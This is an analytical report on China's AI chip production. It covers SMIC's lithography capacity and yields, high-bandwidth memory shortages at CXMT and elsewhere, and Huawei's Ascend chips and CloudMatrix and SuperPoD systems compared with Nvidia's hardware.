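TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that yields on large dies would be too low for N+3 to be viable for data center chips. That looks too pessimistic, since Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3 and that one version was in mass production in early 2026. Two months after its first assessment, TechInsights considered in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) whether Huawei could get around the low yields by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies. Huawei can also accept yields that a commercial foundry would reject, because it has no access to a better process and its customers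 have few alternatives.

### How many wafers can one scanner support?

Multipatterning uses up scanner time. If one exposure means printing one mask's pattern across a whole wafer, a scanner's monthly capacity is:

wafers per month = exposures per hour × hours × availability / exposures per wafer

A scanner that makes 100 exposures an hour and is available for 70 percent of a 720-hour month makes about 50,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 30 to 40 immersion exposures, one scanner can handle roughly 1,300 to 1,700 wafers a month. The 30 to 40 range is consistent with ASML's figure of 34 and with Patel and colleagues' estimate that about 40 of the more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process are critical.

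The other two inputs are conservative. ASML rates its newest machine of this type at 330 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists uptime above 97 percent for an older model. Factories rarely reach these speeds, because difficult layers need more light and scanners sometimes wait for wafers. Patel and colleagues assumed 165 exposures an hour around the clock, but also that all 60 layers would need the best scanners. Their inputs give about 2,000 wafers a month, so 1,300 to 2,000 seems a reasonable range for 7 nm. N+4 would need more exposures, which would lower the figure.

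In 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced ASML immersion scanners, including 15 for its first 7 nm factory. Thirty could support 39,000 to 60,000 wafers a month if SMIC used them for nothing else. SMIC's fleet has probably grown since. ASML sold 70 percent of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to a congressional report cited in Taipei Times (2025). At ASML's usual volume, 70 percent would be about 90 machines, though memory makers and producers of older chips bought many of them.

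SMIC could build up this fleet because the rules depend on who is buying a machine and for what purpose, but the same machine can serve several customers and purposes. Ball (2025) told the US Congress that the Dutch government still lets certain Chinese companies buy the NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chip, although the machine can also make 7 nm chips. TSMC used the original model to raise its own 7 nm output to over 100,000 wafers a month, according to Patel and colleagues. American rules also treat two SMIC buildings as separate factories, but SemiAnalysis found that an overhead track carries wafers between them. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that access to older scanners has let Chinese chipmakers expand much faster than American officials expected.

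The installed machines still need spare parts and maintenance, so a ban on servicing would threaten SMIC's existing production as well as its growth. Chinese-built scanners are not yet ready to replace them. Each scanner also works with a machine that applies, bakes and develops the photoresist. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89 percent of the world market for these machines in 2022, according to James. Kingsemi, the Chinese alternative, has reached 28 nm.

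Deliveries may be slowing. James reports that China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33 percent in 2025 to about 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

### Capacity and expansion plans

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. They all come from analysts or unnamed sources, because SMIC does not report 7 nm production separately.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. But in February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month (reported in ARY News, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*, 2026). UBS estimated a capacity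 of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all processes from 28 nm down (reported in Tom's Hardware, *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*), so capacity at 7 nm would be much lower.

Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, because a new production line can spend months processing test wafers. The sources may also define "advanced" differently. The evidence supports only a rough range of 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for late 2026. Even 60,000 would be only about 12 percent of SMIC's total capacity, which AnySilicon gives as the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer counts as 2.25 8-inch wafers.

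China has ambitious plans to expand its production of advanced chips. The Financial Times reported that SMIC intended to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, and according to TrendForce, three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could together have more capacity than SMIC's comparable lines. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry Hua Hong, at the government's direction according to Ahmad and Wagner. Nikkei's sources said China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some said Beijing wants another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

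At an estimated 1,300 to 2,000 wafers per immersion scanner each month, the target of 100,000 wafers a month would occupy roughly 50 to 77 scanners. China probably owns that many, but would have to divert some from other products. The target of another 500,000 would require roughly 250 to 385 more scanners, equal to two to three years of ASML's entire immersion output at its usual rate. That is out of reach by 2030 unless "advanced" includes much simpler chips. SMIC's recent pace is also a reason for caution. It added about 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in the second quarter of 2026, across all its processes.

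### The dies that came from TSMC

Huawei's past shipments of AI chips are a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because many of the dies came from Taiwan. In 2024, Huawei circumvented American export controls by buying roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company that Epoch AI describes as a shell.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. They estimate that it shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would have needed roughly 2 million dies, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, although Huawei also used some from SMIC.

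In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months, which would leave Huawei dependent on SMIC from about mid-2026. SMIC can probably meet the demand. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 would require 3 million dies. If SMIC made them all as 400 mm² dies, with 50 working dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 5,000 wafers a month. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimeter, almost twice the illustrative rate, it would need about 13,000, still below the lowest ceiling these sources give for China's advanced output.

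## Why is memory the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips?

Huawei can probably get more logic dies from SMIC than it can use, because each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China has barely begun to make HBM and can no longer legally import advanced versions. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910B, far more than Huawei had memory for. They note that in that year's trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

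### Why AI models need fast memory

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time.

Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters of one byte each, uses all of them for every token, and runs on one Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion operations a second. To write a token, the processor must fetch all 80 GB of parameters from memory and perform about two operations on each parameter. The arithmetic takes 0.16 milliseconds. If the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second (TB/s), fetching the parameters takes 20 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

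In prefill, the processor can fetch each parameter once and use it for every token of the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 seconds of arithmetic but still only about 20 milliseconds of fetching. Slower memory, at 1.6 TB/s, would raise the fetching time to 50 milliseconds. That would hardly affect prefill, but it would cut decode speed from 50 tokens a second to 20.

Operators can reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because one fetch of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. In this example, about 125 users would keep the processor busy. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation (the KV cache) and has to read each user's cache separately. Long conversations therefore make memory the limit again.

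### How HBM is made

HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, and at 9.2 billion bits a second on each line, it delivers about 1.2 TB/s. Only short, dense wiring can carry so many lines, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor. Production takes six main steps:

1. A factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, HBM3 dies are three or four times as large as ordinary DRAM dies, so each wafer holds fewer of them.
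2. An etching tool cuts narrow holes into the silicon, and other tools line them and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers. They are 3 to 5 micrometers wide and less than 100 deep, according to Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*
3. A grinder thins the wafer to tens of micrometers. The wafer would break on its own at this thickness, so workers first glue it to a carrier.
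4. The factory cuts the wafer into dies and sorts out the bad ones.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve memory dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.
6. The manufacturer tests the finished stack.

Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, with heat, pressure and a film between the layers. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a molding compound. This is faster and removes heat better, but it makes thin dies more likely to warp. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly adopting the SK Hynix method. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with the Japanese company Namics, which sells it only to SK Hynix, so CXMT has to develop one with another supplier.

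### How the losses multiply

A stack works only if all of its dies work. If 30 percent of CXMT's memory dies were good and it stacked them without testing, only one eight-layer stack in about 15,000 would work (0.3⁸). Testing the dies first avoids this, but the losses from the two stages still multiply. With 30 percent good dies and 70 percent successful assembly, the usable output is:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21 percent

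CXMT would then have to make about 38 memory dies for each working stack of eight, while SK Hynix, with an estimated yield of around 70 percent, needs about 11. A 70 percent success rate over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly.

The 30 and 70 percent figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). They are weak evidence because the Hungarian text, read literally, says that the later steps increase the yield. Their product, 21 percent, is within the 20 to 30 percent range in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), but that report does not confirm the two separate figures.

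If this split is right, CXMT has more to gain from raising the share of good dies than from improving assembly. Doubling that share would double output, while perfect assembly would raise it by only 43 percent. Zakaria reports problems at both stages. CXMT has struggled to introduce a new gate material into the transistors around its memory cells, which lowers die yield, and the new bonding method takes time to master.

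Newer estimates differ. Morgan Stanley wrote on December 5, 2026, that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40 percent, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put the yield after final testing at around 25 percent. The banks may be measuring yield at different stages, and neither figure comes from CXMT.

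### The foreign stockpile

Until now, Huawei's AI chips have relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung had failed to win a place in the leading Western AI chips, so it had memory to sell. It shipped about 7 million stacks to China between December 2, 2024, when Washington announced export controls on HBM, and December 31, when full compliance became mandatory.

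Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one chip in five failed in packaging. On those assumptions, making 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining stacks would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them all in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025.

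Smuggling may have made the stock last longer. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied HBM to China inside non-working chips. They believe this route had closed by September 2025, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after the scheme came to light. Epoch AI treats unusual revenue at the same two companies as a sign of smuggling and estimates the amount of memory by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that this would be enough for about 150,000 910C chips from memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 of the newer 950DT chips in 2026.

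Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. A jump in revenue can have other causes, and the assumed price may be too low. Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged such prices, the same revenue would correspond to much less memory.

### CXMT's production

CXMT started in 2016 as a joint project of the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city of Hefei, whose investment funds paid for about 80 percent of the first phase. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and recruited engineers who had worked at Qimonda, Micron and other foreign companies. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, according to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

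CXMT has been slower to produce HBM than ordinary memory. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. Mass production then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers.

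In August 2026, CXMT reportedly began risk production of HBM3E, making a small volume before the process was fully proven. Notebookcheck thought high-volume production might follow within weeks. Two months later, CXMT was still sending samples to chip designers. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. This fits Zakaria's earlier assessment that CXMT's manufacturing process was good enough for HBM3 but not for later generations.

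CXMT has plenty of wafers, but it uses few of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that to change:

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers per month | Wafers for HBM | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The first row is an estimate, and the rest are forecasts. The forecasts assume that CXMT will make more HBM against its short-term commercial interest. The memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push the company to make more HBM anyway, which seems likely given how badly Chinese chip designers need it.

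Packaging could also hold back growth. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai was due to open in mid-2026 but has been delayed to the end of the year, according to 장. Huawei will also have to share what CXMT makes. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, were testing CXMT's HBM in September, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

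### XMC and YMTC

XMC, a Wuhan foundry controlled by the flash memory maker YMTC, is the other Chinese company that Epoch AI expects to supply Huawei with HBM. Tom's Hardware reported that XMC began an HBM packaging project around 2024 and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. That would be a tenth of the capacity Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have by the end of 2026.

XMC's project uses hybrid bonding, which joins the dies' copper pads directly, without solder. The HBM industry is gradually moving to this method because it increases bandwidth and helps tall stacks shed heat. YMTC has used it for years to make flash memory, so its experience could help CXMT if the two companies form a partnership, according to Tom's Hardware. However, YMTC bonds whole wafers of flash memory together, which is a different task from stacking eight or more thin DRAM dies.

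YMTC is also moving into DRAM. Half of its new plant's capacity will go to DRAM, according to Nikkei reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. This would make YMTC less dependent on CXMT for dies, but it is much newer to DRAM than CXMT and has yet to show that it can make HBM dies in volume. A smaller company, JHICC, makes limited quantities of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM.

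### Huawei's workaround

Huawei split its 2026 chip into two versions that share a logic die but use different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, half that of the older 910C. The 950DT is for decode and has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, with 144 GB of memory or, in a smaller version, 96 GB.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made a lot of LPDDR but hardly any HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total output.

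In 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million AI chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That production forecast now looks too pessimistic. Their criticism of slower memory has some merit, though, because the 950PR is a poor choice for decode. An operator has to pair it with faster chips and send each prompt's KV cache to them. Slower memory therefore saves HBM in prefill, but generating every answer still requires chips with high bandwidth. Nvidia also sells a chip with 1.6 TB/s of cheaper memory, the RTX Pro 6000, so splitting prefill and decode between different chips can make sense even for companies that can buy HBM.

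### Who makes Huawei's "own" memory?

Huawei describes the memory in the 950 series as its own but has not named a manufacturer. This is puzzling if, as Downing reported, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

The memory in the 950PR may not be standard HBM. TrendForce, citing Chinese media, described it as HBM that Huawei developed in-house. According to Epoch AI, CXMT makes it, either as LPDDR or to a custom design. Both accounts can be true if Huawei designed the memory and CXMT manufactures it.

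The 950DT is harder to explain, because its bandwidth requires real HBM. DIGITIMES's report of samples suggests that CXMT is the supplier, while Zuhair, in *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026*, names XMC as Huawei's partner. Epoch AI expects HBM from both companies and estimates that they could supply enough in 2026 for 240,000 chips of the 96 GB version. Each chip has four stacks, so Huawei would need close to a million working stacks, plus more to cover any losses in packaging. The estimate looks too high if CXMT only began limited production in November, unless it had already made a good deal of HBM3.

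CXMT's stacks may also be too slow. If they only reach the standard HBM3 speed of about 0.8 TB/s, four of them would provide 3.3 TB/s, short of the 4 TB/s that Huawei advertises for the 950DT. Smuggled foreign memory could fill part of the gap. The most convincing evidence of that would be a teardown of a 950DT, like the one that found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C.

### What would relieve the shortage?

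Better yields would help soonest, because CXMT could make more HBM from the same wafers. Raising the yield from 25 to 60 percent would multiply its output by 2.4. CXMT has already sent customers a revised HBM3E design that should raise the yield, and some in the Chinese industry expect 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. According to Chinese media cited by 장, Samsung and SK Hynix also had low yields, of only 10 to 20 percent, when they began making HBM3E in 2024, and industry estimates now put them at around 70 percent. But both companies had already made several generations of HBM and could buy the best equipment.

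China can obtain most of the equipment for stacking. Epoch AI lists dicing machines, die bonders and most inspection tools as free of export controls, but American rules restrict the tools that fill the vias with copper. Patel and colleagues say the controls also cover the most advanced bonders for HBM3, made by the South Korean company Hanmi, but that CXMT could use older ones at lower speed. AMEC sells an etcher for the vias whose stated specifications exceed what HBM needs.

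The harder equipment problem is making the dies for later generations. Zakaria expects CXMT to get through two more generations of DRAM with multipatterning, as Micron did, and to struggle without EUV machines after that. Newer HBM also needs a better base die, and the leading suppliers now have TSMC make theirs on advanced logic processes. CXMT could use a DRAM process for the HBM4 base die, but this would reduce bandwidth by about 10 percent. For HBM4E, both the DRAM dies and the base die would be difficult to make. CXMT can therefore probably make much more HBM3E in the next few years, while its rivals move on to faster memory.

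AI developers could also reduce the data that a chip has to fetch. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the model's size and the data read per token, though it can make the model less accurate. Smaller KV caches would help with long conversations. If such methods made slower memory good enough for decode, Huawei could use CXMT's LPDDR in more of its chips. It could also build chips with less memory for each unit of computing power, but then it would need more logic dies, and SMIC could become the bottleneck again.

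Nvidia would benefit from the same methods, and it is short of HBM too. Its Rubin Ultra chip was supposed to have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB.

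## How do Chinese AI chips and clusters compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about a seventh of the 4-bit throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half its memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by joining far more chips into one system. These larger systems work well for some kinds of model, but they need more power, more parts and more careful programming. The software for Huawei's chips has improved quickly. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly failed to train a model on the chips in 2025, but by December 2026 it was using them to serve substantial live traffic.

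### The chips on paper

A chip's peak throughput depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits usually at least doubles the throughput. The table gives throughput in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), and two chips' figures are comparable only at the same precision.

| Chip | Date | Status | Peak throughput (petaflops) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
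| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | Shipped | 2.0 at 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | Shipped | 0.8 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | Shipped | 13.5 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | Shipped | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | In use | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Nvidia's schedule | 35 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
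| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | Planned | 2 at 8-bit, 4 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Planned | 4 at 8-bit, 8 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The Ascend figures are Huawei's own. Most appear in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the latest memory figures for the 960DT.

Many of the chips Huawei sells probably fall short of these figures. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Shan and Patel explain that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, so it pairs weaker memory with weaker processors and sells the result as a lesser model. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew about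 200 watts while idle.

The 950DT had reached customers by November 2026. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a 950DT cluster for foreign clients opened that month in southern China and cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million). If each chip costs $20,000, the cluster has at most 7,500 chips, even if none of the money went to the building or network.

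Huawei also said at its annual conference in September 2026 that its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The chips may not be available in large numbers by those dates. The 960DT would match the 8-bit throughput of Nvidia's H100 and have almost three times its bandwidth, but it would arrive more than four years after the H100 first shipped.

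The new date would lower a widely quoted estimate of Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI projected that the lead per chip would grow from about 7 times (the B300 over the 950) to 17.5 times in 2027 (Rubin's 35 petaflops over the 950's 2), assuming that the 960 would arrive only at the end of that year. If the 960DT ships early in 2027, the lead still grows, but only to about 9 times. Epoch AI expects the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024.

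The doubling from the 950 to the 960 may also barely raise the total computing power Huawei can produce. Both generations use SMIC's N+3 process, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon into each package. A chip with twice the silicon takes up twice as much of a wafer, so each wafer yields about half as many chips.

### Five ways to measure the gap

The 950DT looks worst in raw arithmetic and best in bandwidth for the money.

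| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit throughput | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.75 times |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| 4-bit throughput per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The last two rows depend on Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. Huawei has not published an authoritative price. If the 950DT cost $30,000, Nvidia would offer 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar as Huawei. If it cost $15,000, Huawei would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia.

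Bandwidth matters most for decode, so a company that mainly serves chatbots may find the 950DT reasonable value. Arithmetic speed matters more for training. Developers mostly train with 8 or 16 bits, so the 4-bit comparison somewhat exaggerates Nvidia's lead there. At 8 bits, the B300 reaches roughly 4.5 petaflops, or 4.5 times as much as the 950DT.

The tie in bandwidth per dollar probably won't last. Rubin has 5.5 times the 950DT's bandwidth, so it would have to cost $110,000 to offer the same bandwidth per dollar. An operator who buys two Ascends instead of one B300 also has to pay for twice as many rack slots and network connections.

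### The other Chinese designers

Epoch AI works on the assumption that Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. Huawei's lead may shrink, because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are expanding production and competing with it for scarce memory.

Public specifications for these companies' chips are patchy. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) catalogs the world's commercial AI chips for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its Chinese entries include Alibaba's HanGuang 800, Baidu's Kunlun II, Biren's BR100, Cambricon's MLU370-X8 and Moore Threads' MTT S2000, all from 2022 or earlier. Newer chips exist, but their makers have disclosed much less about them than Huawei has about its Ascend line.

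Alibaba and Baidu run large clouds and develop their own models, so they are guaranteed customers for their chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin. Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips in April 2025. A state television report that September showed a T-Head accelerator with 96 GB of memory, as much as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China.

The independent companies have to win outside customers, and they have raised money on the stock market to do so:

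- **Cambricon** makes data center chips and has been listed in Shanghai since 2020. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times that of a year earlier.
- **Moore Threads** sells graphics processors for games and office computers as well as for AI. It raised about 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025.
- **MetaX** makes general-purpose graphics processors and raised about 4.2 billion yuan in Shanghai the same month.
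- **Biren** raised about HK$5.6 billion ($700 million) in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Each of these companies maintains its own programming software, so a developer who adapts a model to Cambricon's chips has to redo much of the work for Biren's. This is one reason many customers may prefer to settle on Huawei.

### CloudMatrix 384

Chips that run a model together spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. To reduce these delays, Huawei uses its fastest network to connect 384 Ascend 910C chips in its CloudMatrix 384 system, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack.

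*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Most of the team work for Huawei, and the rest work for the AI cloud company SiliconFlow. The system has 48 servers in 12 racks, and each server holds eight Ascend chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Four more racks hold another 112 switch chips, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips links to all 16 chips in a different group. Each chip in these groups has 48 ports, one for every server, so data from any chip can reach any other server through only one switch outside the servers.

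The network is non-blocking, meaning the links that leave a server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at the same time. Sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Each chip can send about 0.4 TB/s. A B300 can send 0.9 TB/s to the other chips in its rack but only 0.1 TB/s beyond it.

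The test model was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 subnetworks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Zuo and colleagues used 12 servers for prefill and 20 for decode. The decode servers have 320 dies, enough for each die to hold a single expert, with some experts duplicated. Each token must therefore travel to several dies and back in each of these layers, and CloudMatrix handles this kind of traffic well.

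| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Ascend relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default settings | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| Prefill, if the load were perfectly balanced | 6,688 | 7,417 | 90% |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 89% |

The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, published the H100 results separately, and Huawei did not test the two systems side by side. The decode settings also differed. The H100s served 128 requests at a time and took about 56 milliseconds per token, while the Ascends served 96 requests and took 49 milliseconds.

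The Ascend 910C processes more tokens per teraflop than the H100, as Zuo and colleagues emphasize. For prefill, this suggests good engineering, because the 910C has only about three quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit throughput. It means less for decode, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The 910C has 96 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth and reached 89 percent of its decode speed. The paper's summary gives 6,688 tokens a second as the prefill result, but that figure is a projection for a perfectly balanced load.

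A smaller experiment provides better evidence that the network performs well. Developers can hide communication delays by splitting the work in two, so that one half computes while the other waits for data. This raised decode throughput by at most 9.4 percent on CloudMatrix, compared with a reported 35 percent on H100 clusters. The gain was smaller on CloudMatrix because its Ascend chips already spent less time waiting for data.

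SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kW and delivers 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, while Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 145 kW and delivers 180 petaflops. By these estimates, CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

Customers have still bought Huawei's 910C systems. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, more than half of the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. The true number is lower if Huawei also counted smaller configurations.

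### From 384 chips to 8,192

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 128 computing cabinets, with another 32 cabinets for networking. Its peak of 16 exaflops (16,000 petaflops) at 4-bit precision equals that of about 17 racks of B300s, or six to seven racks of Rubin chips.

Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of this size, so it uses a hierarchy. Each rack has 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while data sent to a distant chip pass through several shared links that may be congested.

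Huawei's advertised bandwidth of 2 TB/s per chip, or about 1 TB/s in each direction, therefore measures something different from Nvidia's figure. It is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may arrive more slowly. If the links between pods could carry a quarter of what the chips can send, and every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get only 0.25 TB/s. The real fraction is unknown because Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which Epoch AI considers essential for judging the design.

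How much this matters depends on how developers divide the work among chips. Chips that split single matrix multiplications (tensor parallelism) exchange data constantly and should be close together, while groups of chips that train on different batches of data (data parallelism) communicate much less and can be far apart. Models with many experts are a promising case for the SuperPoD because their messages are frequent but very small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. Spreading the experts over more chips also leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The SuperPoD could perform well if the software keeps most of this traffic local.

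Google's pods are a precedent. They connect 9,216 of its own TPU chips, and communication within them also depends on where the chips sit. But Google has had years to adapt its software to this arrangement.

Size also makes failures more frequent. If each chip, together with its share of cables and switches, fails on average once in five years, a training run on 8,192 Ascends would have a failure about every five hours. A run on about 1,200 B300s, which have the same 4-bit throughput, would have one every day and a half. Large systems are also hard to assemble. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip racks.

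Clusters need optical connections because copper cables only work over short distances, but these connections add to power use. In its Ascend 960 system, Huawei plans to move the optical parts close to the processors. 财经网 reports that 5,500 of the new units would replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips. (TechNode gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits the units' stated capacity better.) Huawei also claims that the system will run twice as long between failures and be available 99.8 percent of the time, or all but about 17 hours a year.

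Huawei cut the planned size of its 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips in the version it announced in 2025 to 4,096 in the version it presented in 2026. The smaller system would have the same 8-bit throughput as the 950 SuperPoD with half as many chips, so better chips seem to have reduced the need for enormous systems.

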